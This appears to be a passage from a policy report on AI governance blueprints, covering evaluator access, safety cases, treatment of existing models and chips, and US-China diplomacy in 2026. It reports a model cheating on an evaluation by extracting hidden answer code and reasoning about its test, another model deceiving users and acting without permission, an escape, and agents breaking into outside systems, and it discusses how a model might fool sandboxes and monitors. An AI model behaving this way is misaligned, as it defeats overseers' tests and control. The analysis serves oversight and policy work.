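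METR has no comparable business with Anthropic. Six METR staff will get access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except to user data, legal matters and model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but can ask it to black out information in categories agreed beforehand.

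On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
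- Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to some staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as an Illinois auditor would. An authority would need both kinds of audit.

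It would also need employees who felt free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even when staff talk, Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

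For an earlier METR study, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR internal data and let it interview staff over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. A licensing authority could require the unredacted version by law, so this obstacle seems easier to remove than the technical ones.

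### A measurement between 11 and 270 hours

Auditors and safety cases both rely on evaluations. In June, METR (2026) had serious trouble with an evaluation meant to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

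The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

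If a treaty required special approval for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would fall below the limit under METR's usual method and above it under the other two. Even the usual method's interval includes values on both sides of the limit. The developer and the regulator could therefore each choose an estimate that supported the outcome they wanted.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI could review the report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that drew on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

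Better access wouldn't solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford added that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

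Tests are more useful for finding a danger than for ruling one out. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model deceived users more than its predecessor had and carried out tasks without permission. A clean result would have been harder to interpret. METR writes that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

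Whether today's evaluations are enough depends on who bears the burden of proof. They can provide some of the evidence for a pause under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, where the institutes have to find an unacceptable risk, but they can't provide the proof of safety that Miotti wants from every developer in the middle tier.

### What a safety case can show in 2026

OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, say that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines call full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledge that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

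The documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review that follows. A colleague from outside the authoring team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

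By November OpenAI said it was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or release. This is progress on a duty that was mostly theoretical in 2023. But the September guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They apply to reinforcement learning, which usually follows the main training phase, so a capable model may exist before anyone writes the document.

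In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises the guidelines but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that the method relies on a list of risks that may be incomplete.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". This standard is much harder to meet for a general-purpose model than for a railway signal, because an engineer can describe the signal's context fairly completely, while the model will be used in many settings that its developer never considered.

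*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. METR argued this way about Sol's research ability, and its conclusion stood even though the main measurement failed. This argument will be harder to make for each stronger model. Once it no longer works, the developer has to show that its controls would hold or that the model wouldn't try to cause harm. The September escape counts against relying on controls alone, and METR's worry about undetected misbehaviour applies to claims about the model's intentions.

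### Why a numerical limit is out of reach

Some drafters want a safety case to prove that risk stays below a numerical limit. Barten's example was a 0.002% (1 in 50,000) chance per year of losing control, which is too small for testing alone to establish.

If a model has a probability *p* of failing one trial, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1−*p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% after about 3/*p* trials, so testers need that many without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the true probability is below *p*. For a probability of 1 in 50,000, they need about 150,000 trials.

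Even that would be enough only if the model had one opportunity a year to escape. If it had a million a year, the chance of failure at each would have to be below 2 in 100 billion, and testers would need about 150 billion trials without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way when it recognised a test. That last assumption is doubtful, because METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

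Nuclear engineers estimate the small probability of an accident by combining the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. An AI developer could try this with layers of protection. If a sandbox failed once in 100 attempts and a monitor missed one escape in 100, the risk of an undetected escape would be 1 in 10,000 per attempt, provided the two failures were independent. They might not be, because a model clever enough to escape the sandbox might also be clever enough to fool the monitor. This calculation can help a company find its weakest layer but is a poor basis for certifying that extinction is unlikely.

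### Asking permission and switching off

Approval before training requires little of the developer beyond submitting documents and waiting. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's 11-day pause show that companies can wait, at least briefly. OpenAI's vetoes already resemble an approval procedure, but everyone who holds a veto works for the company.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for American legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they include government power to block models found to be unsafe, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The gap suggests that longer waits would hurt the company if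 its competitors didn't also wait.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they leave open how this would be enforced. A developer could follow the procedure in either approval scheme, but whether it ever received approval would depend on the evidence the authority demanded.

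Aguirre's top licensed tier also requires a kill switch that nobody can remove. OpenAI has built a switch that stops research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is part of inference infrastructure that OpenAI controls, so the company could presumably remove it. It also wouldn't stop a copy of the model running on another cluster, whether a thief or the model itself made the copy.

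To make a switch permanent, governments would probably have to put it in the chips, and it would work only on chips that had it. Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype of the monitoring features it would build on. No developer can meet this duty alone, however much it spends on safety.

### When nobody qualifies for the licence

If no developer can meet a tier's licensing requirements, the tier is in practice a ban. The table shows where that ban would begin if regulators read each draft strictly.

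| Draft | Duty that nobody can meet yet | Where the ban would begin |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, *Taking control* | Proof that the risk of extinction is acceptably low | At the lower threshold (10²¹ FLOP in the companion treaty) |
| ControlAI | Safety case for a highly capable model | At whatever capability the regulator considers dangerous |
| *Keep the Future Human*, RT-3 | Guarantee of safety and a permanent kill switch | At the release of systems strong in all three traits |
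| Trager and colleagues | None in the outline | Nowhere |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | None before an adverse finding | Nowhere in advance |
| MIRI agreement, middle band | None | At its stated cap, 10²⁴ FLOP |

Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer needs only an approved safety and security plan to train an RT-3 system. The impossible duties apply later, when it wants to release the model. Companies could therefore accumulate powerful models that they could never legally release. Each model would be a target for thieves and would give its developer a reason to lobby for weaker rules. Requiring the guarantee before training starts would prevent this, but would also stop the research that might make a guarantee possible.

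Some drafters would be content with a ban in practice. Unlike an explicit ban, it would mean that the first developer to find a convincing proof of safety could get a licence without governments renegotiating a treaty. Companies would also have a strong commercial reason to look for that proof.

Regulators under pressure to approve a model may accept a 100-page safety case because it is thorough. OpenAI's guidelines would make such documents more thorough without making the underlying risk measurable. A treaty could make this less likely by requiring duties that developers can already carry out, and separately setting a cap at the point beyond which nobody yet knows how to show that a system is safe.

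## What happens to existing models, chips and developers

An authority can refuse permission for a model that hasn't been trained yet, but when a treaty takes effect, companies will already be running unapproved models on uncounted chips, and some will be partway through a training run. Lawyers call it "grandfathering" when a rule exempts what existed before it, either permanently or temporarily.

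### Models that companies have already trained

*Keep the Future Human* begins its plan with a pause that covers only "new" training runs that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. No model had used that much compute when the essay came out in March 2025, so the plan needed no exemption for existing models. It might need one now, since a developer may have passed 10²⁷ FLOP without reporting it. The plan's later cap also covers deployment, so a company that started such a run before the pause could legally finish the model but later be barred from using it.

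Developers would also have to report the compute of smaller models, whatever their age, if it exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Strict liability would cover operating a dangerous system as well as creating one. The tier table requires approval before deployment but doesn't specify whether an existing model can stay on sale while a regulator reviews its safety case.

Under MIRI's agreement, people could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that Scher and colleagues estimate took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a cap below what already exists. That treaty listed by name the warships its members had to scrap, but the draft agreement has no such list for models. It limits further training to 10²³ FLOP, which is one five-thousandth of the compute originally used to train a model the size of Grok 4. That might be enough to correct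 some faults, but not for a major update. Developers could still improve their products with better prompts or by connecting a model to other software, because neither changes the model's parameters.

The limit on further training would be hard to enforce for models that anyone can download. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed to run unmonitored, would reach the limit in about ten weeks.

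ControlAI's brief has no rule specifically for models that predate the regulator. Its application licence covers changes to "approved AI models", which excludes these models because nobody approved them. The brief's four prohibitions do apply to them. One forbids deploying a system without a safety case, so a regulator could demand a safety case for a model that has been on sale for years, and delete the model if its developer had none. Control over the strongest existing systems would then depend on safety cases that developers don't yet know how to make.

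Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty has the same 10²⁴ FLOP cap as MIRI's agreement but is harsher, because it prohibits possessing and using a system above the cap as well as developing one. Under that wording, OpenAI could not keep even GPT-4.

Other drafts could apply to existing models indirectly. Trager and colleagues propose a licence that begins with a review before training, which a finished model could not undergo, but their regulator would also control what happens after release. Dalrymple's rules would count an old model's compute towards any new model built on it. *Introducing Plan A* describes the deal as letting companies keep selling their models from monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capabilities. The ceiling would presumably start at or above the best model in use, since a lower one would force companies to withdraw products.

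### The European rule for older models

The EU's AI Act, a binding law, gives developers of existing models extra time to comply. Under Article 111, a company that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027. A model released there later gets no extra time, even if its training finished before the cutoff. The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies on 2 August 2026, so for a year it can fine the maker of a newer model for neglecting duties that the maker of an older one doesn't have to meet yet.

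A law like this needs a test for when an old model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. The original developer's later training on the same base counts as further development of the same model, however much compute it uses.

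The table applies this test and three of the blueprints to a company that trains Llama 3.1 405B further.

| Rules | 10²⁴ FLOP of further training | 2×10²⁵ FLOP of further training |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Still the old model | New model; its duties apply from release |
| MIRI agreement | Banned | Banned |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Company reports a total of 3.9×10²⁵ | Company reports a total of 5.8×10²⁵ |
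| ControlAI's brief | Probably no licence | Training licence |

A test based on a fraction gives the largest models the largest allowance. An outside company could add 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times what GPT-4 took to train, to an open model of Grok 4's size without becoming responsible for a new model. A fixed limit like MIRI's avoids this, as does the running total in *Keep the Future Human*. With the running total, regulators also don't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

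### Exempting old models or recalling them

Exempting old models makes an agreement much easier to accept, because companies keep their income and customers keep software they rely on. *Keep the Future Human* quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could produce 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a larger one. But he assumed that developers could keep refining those models in all kinds of ways. MIRI's limit on further training would prevent much of that refinement, so the exemption would preserve less of the benefit than his estimate suggests.

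The exemption also means that the rules for new models do not cover the strongest existing ones. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. The exemption therefore gets harder to defend each year the agreement is delayed.

Governments can apply a rule retroactively to a closed model because it runs only on computers its developer controls. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, reports that the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 and forced the company to remove them from public access. A ban on possession, like the one in the 2023 treaty, would be harder to check because inspectors would have to establish that no copy remained.

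A government has no realistic way to recall published weights. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so it fits on one ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how many people have a copy. A government could still stop cloud companies from offering the model, but that would inconvenience law-abiding customers more than anyone who had downloaded it for a harmful purpose.

### The rush before a deadline

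If a treaty exempts every model finished by a certain date, each company has a reason to finish the largest model it can before then, and to shorten its safety tests to meet the date. At the speed implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, 100,000 H100s can perform about 9×10²⁶ FLOP in six months, so a company could train a model with nearly twice the compute used for Grok 4 while diplomats were still negotiating.

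The European deadline offers a little evidence against such a rush. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, although releasing it a week earlier would have given the company two more years to comply with the Act. OpenAI apparently did not think the extra time was worth hurrying for. A treaty that banned larger models for decades would give companies a much stronger reason to release early, so they might behave differently.

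Drafters can reduce the reward for rushing to train models before the cut-off in several ways. They could backdate the cut-off to the day negotiations began, although that wouldn't help with weights that a company published in the meantime. MIRI's limit on further training makes an exempt model less valuable, because its owner can't develop it much. The cap in *Keep the Future Human* removes most of the reason to rush past 10²⁷ FLOP, because a company couldn't use the resulting model, but it could still hurry to train one just below that figure.

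### Chips that are already installed

MIRI's agreement gives each state 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The state must also submit a register of the chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same 120-day deadline.

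Most large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could rely on its constitutional power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

Plan A also moves chips into audited sites. Friedman objects that the plan assumes a president can quickly reorganise a privately owned industry, when Congress controls spending and the courts hear property and constitutional claims. Compensation would resolve some of those claims, but Congress would have to approve the money. A few large lawsuits could easily last longer than 120 days.

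Prohibited training could also go undetected during the 120 days, because MIRI's training limits apply at once but inspectors may not yet know where all the chips are. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. In 120 days, 1,000 H100s could perform about 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times the cap. One remedy they consider is to start with the largest sites, giving those with more than 100,000 chips 10 days to comply and those with more than 10,000 another 30. They note that a staged deadline might also give states more opportunities to hide chips.

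Drafters disagree about whether old chips are worth tracking down. Belfield's chip agreement concentrates on new sales because Belfield expects new chip generations to make a stockpile obsolete. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the world's total. They are right under a halt, because 100,000 hidden H100s can train the same forbidden model however many other chips exist. The share matters more under Plan A, which relies on hidden projects falling behind. The plan's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips is shaky, because *Additional Research for Plan A*, by the same team, reports "substantial uncertainty" about how covert projects would work.

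*Keep the Future Human* would leave existing chips in place, add controls to some of them through software updates, and use more secure designs in later generations. Updating software would be much quicker than moving hardware, but an owner who wanted to cheat could refuse the update. ControlAI's compute licence applies to data centres "operating above" its threshold, including those already built, though the brief sets no deadline for them to apply.

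Home computers and phones could stay outside these rules for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on such devices would take 5–10% of all those in the world. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips rather than home devices.

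### Companies already at the frontier

MIRI's agreement would protect companies that already own a large exempt model. Newcomers could train with at most 10²⁴ FLOP, while the owner of a Grok 4-sized model could keep selling a product made with 500 times as much. The ban on research into better algorithms would make it hard for newcomers to catch up, whereas Plan A's rule on publishing methods would make it easier. Incumbents therefore have more to gain from MIRI's exemption than from Plan A's publishing rule, although MIRI's agreement would also prevent them from selling anything much better.

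### A company halfway through a run

Suppose that when one of the blueprints takes effect, a company is selling a model that took 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train and has completed 8×10²⁶ FLOP of a 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP training run.

Under *Keep the Future Human*, the run isn't "new", so the pause as written wouldn't stop it. The company would still do well to end it early, because a model above 10²⁷ FLOP would become illegal to use once the cap was law. The run would have to stop somewhat below the cap, since fine-tuning and the compute spent on each answer count towards the same total. The company would also need a safety case before deploying the finished model if it was strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and perhaps before continuing to sell the older model if that was strong in all three.

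ControlAI's brief doesn't settle whether a developer needs a training licence to finish a run that began before licences existed. A strict regulator would stop the run until the company had submitted its plans for reducing risk and shutting the model down, while a lenient one would let the run finish. Since the brief has no compute cap, the company could eventually use the full-sized model if the regulator accepted a safety case for it and judged that it did not surpass human intelligence. The older model would also need a safety case.

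Under MIRI's agreement, the company could keep selling its existing model from a monitored data centre, but would have to stop the training run immediately. If inspectors treated the unfinished model as a new one, its total compute would already be 800 times the cap. If they treated it as an old one, the company could add at most 10²³ FLOP, which might take a large cluster less than an hour at the run's previous pace. The article on training requires states to halt a run that is over the limit, but not to make the company delete the model. Negotiators would need to add a clause on whether the company could run this unfinished model, which would already have used more compute than the one it sells.

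## What each blueprint asks of governments, and where governments stand

None of these rules binds developers until a government adopts it. A single country could begin implementing some of the drafts by passing an ordinary law, but others have no effect until the United States and China have both signed.

### What has to happen before each draft can start

| Draft | States needed at the start | Largest concession | Hardest thing to verify | Could one country begin alone? |
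|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | One, then chip-making allies | Companies report large runs | Undeclared runs | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | United States, then China and other chip makers | No runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | All the compute behind a model's answers | Yes |
| ControlAI's brief | One | Limits on AI-assisted research | Whether a model surpasses humans | Yes |
| Trager and colleagues | Several large markets | Trade with uncertified states | Whether a regulator enforces its law | Partly, with a licensing law |
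| Stauffacher | States with frontier developers | Binding rules on a few models | Whether a model is far ahead of its rivals | Only the voluntary layer |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | United States and China | A halt after an adverse finding | Another country's judgement of risk | Partly, with domestic audits |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Any two | All models above 10²⁴ FLOP, old and new | That no copies remain | Partly, with a national cap |
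| MAGIC and TAISC | The main AI powers | Their own frontier projects | Secret rival projects | Partly, with a national cap |
| Plan A | United States and China | Trade secrets, and the safety of new data centres | What chips are computing | Partly, with national regulation |
| MIRI agreement | United States and China | Frontier training and some research | Research on algorithms | No |

Some first steps are useful even if only one country takes them. Requiring companies to report large training runs, for example, lets a government see what its own companies are doing. But a halt loses much of its value if only one country observes it, because companies elsewhere soon catch up. ControlAI's brief includes both kinds of measure. Its licences would be useful at home from the first day, but its ban on AI that improves AI would slow local companies while foreign rivals carried on.

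Most of the drafts also need new national laws. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The first step in *Keep the Future Human* needs no legislation because the government only asks companies to pause, but companies could refuse. MIRI's agreement and Plan A would need the most new legislation, and both would end up in court over property rights or free speech.

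### Strict drafts and difficult drafts

The next table ranks the drafts by strictness and by difficulty. Strictness is how much a draft would stop a company from doing. Difficulty is how much governments would have to agree on, give up and verify before the draft took effect. Both rankings are rough judgements, and drafts ranked next to each other could easily swap places.

| Draft | Strictness (1 = strictest) | Difficulty (1 = hardest to start) |
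|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 2 | 4 |
| MAGIC and TAISC | 3 | 3 |
| ControlAI's brief | 4 | 8 |
| Plan A | 5 | 2 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 6 | 9 |
| Trager and colleagues | 7 | 7 |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | 8 | 5 |
| Belfield | 9 | 10 |
| Stauffacher | 10 | 6 |

The rankings by strictness and by difficulty of adoption differ most for ControlAI's brief and Stauffacher's treaty. ControlAI's brief would let a regulator refuse every frontier run for lack of a safety case, yet a single legislature could enact it. Stauffacher's treaty would restrict hardly anyone, but governments would still have to negotiate and ratify it. Plan A's rankings also differ. It would let companies build expert-level AI, which MIRI's agreement is meant to prevent, but it would be nearly as hard to start as that agreement because each government would have to give its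 rival a way to destroy its data centres.

Barten argues that a lenient treaty is easier to sign, and for any given set of signatories he is probably right. But a lenient treaty that needs both the United States and China may take longer to achieve than a strict law that needs only one of them, although the strict law would meet much more resistance from domestic companies.

### What inspectors could check now

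MIRI's researchers think governments could already track chip shipments, find very large data centres and check computations inside declared ones. That would be enough to enforce a compute cap at large sites, provided the host country let inspectors in.

A treaty would start from the same shipping records as existing export controls, and those records are only as reliable as the people who keep them. The US government is investigating an executive in the AI chip business for possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The investigation has not proven anything yet, but chips can evidently be diverted under the existing controls.

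Remote verification requires new technology. Estimates of how long it will take to develop range from one to five years, though Aguirre thinks today's chips could support a first version. Until the technology works, a government that joined MIRI's agreement or Plan A would have to accept foreign inspectors on site.

Better chips won't help governments check whether a model is dangerous, a regulator is lax, or a researcher is working on a forbidden method. Governments depend on model tests, access to companies, and informants for those checks. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty therefore needs no new hardware, but it needs the United States and China to let others see their test results, and that access may be harder to get than new hardware.

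### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China produced the nearest thing to an international agreement in 2026. They held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". The Trump administration now uses that term for all AI, not only for the systems these blueprints would ban.

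A channel for incidents would be useful even without a treaty. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. But the announcement didn't define an incident or specify who would answer a call about one.

Trump set limits on the cooperation the next day, when he said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He also said that America led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. Plan A would require him to slow American AI development and open it up to China.

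The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the AI dialogue, had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the dialogue, and no separate session seems to have been reported by early December.

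Bessent, one of the American officials who spoke after the talks, said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and that they would still have to decide which actions are "major". The understanding concerns who authorises military operations, so it does not limit AI training.

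The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had been adamant that regulation would help China, and notes that he gave no details or date. Days earlier, in Shenzhen, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

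The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to world bodies but not to deals between two leaders. In that case MIRI's agreement and Plan A, which start with the United States and China, are more promising in form than schemes that begin with a new agency. But at the same briefing Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would rule out Plan A's idea of placing some within China's reach. He would presumably like the plan's other option, giving each rival a kill switch, even less.

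Meanwhile the dispute over chips worsened on 16 November, when the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit ended without a major breakthrough.

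### A voluntary accord and a bill with licences

At home, the White House prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers audits and controls on frontier models. An executive order signed the same day places no duties on companies. The vice president praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

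The accord could still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign. A court might consider those commitments when deciding whether a developer had been careless. That is a weak form of the liability Aguirre wants, because the victim would still have to prove fault.

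Members of Congress have proposed something much closer to a blueprint. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September, amid what Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as industry and government calls for a pause. The bill would create three tiers in American law:

- Models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations would mostly escape the new rules.
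- Above that level, a company would need authorisation to develop or distribute a model, and approval before deploying it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.
- Nobody could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.

A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the permissions, and its secretary would adjust the threshold every year. The threshold counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer couldn't avoid it by changing the type of arithmetic.

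This is close to ControlAI's brief, which has the same threshold and a similar ban but doesn't require separate approval to release a model. Descriptions of the bill's definition of superintelligence differ. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the bill as covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities. A model that only equals human experts would be banned under the first wording but legal under the second. Miotti and Wasil's treaty and ControlAI's brief differ in the same way.

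Until the department had its full staff and its safety rules, the bill would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning a model above the threshold, or deploying one they hadn't yet released. Even MIRI's agreement would allow small amounts of further training on old models. Delay by officials would prolong the ban. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

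Both versions of the bill are still in committee. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. Both measures would still face Trump's veto. Voters also approved restrictions in about 33 of some 45 local ballot measures on data centres, but they were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, so the results are weak evidence about support for licensing AI models.

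The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for that purpose. This would give the first country to act a way to get others to join, which ControlAI's national brief does not provide.

### The companies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for slower progress so that safety work could keep up, and the heads of rival companies endorsed parts of the idea. His 30 November outline for legislation would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before going further. Together with the power to block unsafe models, these requirements would come close to the later phases of Belfield's national regime.

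Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts thought his outline would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Casar responded by promoting the bill. Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down is also the fear of losing to an authoritarian rival. A verified agreement with China might remove that fear, but a national law can't.

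### How far governments have moved

On one reading of this record, the blueprints are far from adoption. No government has proposed an international licence or a global compute cap, and the American president rejects global regulation of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the November summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The talks since then have produced no published limits on what anyone may train.

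The other reading rests on how quickly positions changed once AI systems began causing trouble. Within eight weeks, Trump went from rejecting any restraints on AI to promising joint guardrails. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems over the summer, and by the end of September the two governments had agreed on a channel for such incidents. The June export controls on Anthropic's models show that the US government can force a company to withdraw a model. Companies have also paused training and delayed models voluntarily.

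Both readings are accurate, but they concern different parts of the blueprints. Governments have moved quickly on measures that require little sacrifice or that they can impose alone. That speed is weak evidence that they would accept foreign inspectors or limits on their own most advanced companies. It does suggest that a worse incident could change what they would accept, and a government that needed a plan quickly would probably use one already drafted.

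| Element | Who has taken it up by the end of 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties above a compute threshold | European Union, Illinois | Yes |
| Independent audits | Illinois from 2028; signatories of the White House accord | Yes in Illinois, no under the accord |
| Government testing before release | The United States, Britain and other members of the institutes' network | Mostly voluntary |
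| Limits on chip exports and remote access | United States | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents | United States and China | Announced, with no published rules |
| Licence before training | Nobody; the Sanders–Casar bill would require one | No |
| Global compute cap, joint laboratory or international inspectors | Nobody | No |

The export controls resemble the chip agreements in several blueprints, but they have a different purpose. Belfield's proposal and that of Trager and colleagues would offer chips to states that accept safety rules, as a reason to join. The United States restricts China's access to chips to stay ahead, and has not offered to relax the controls in return for safety measures. China therefore would not get more chips by regulating its companies more strictly, and has a strong reason to build its own, which would make access to foreign chips a weaker incentive to join a future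 treaty.
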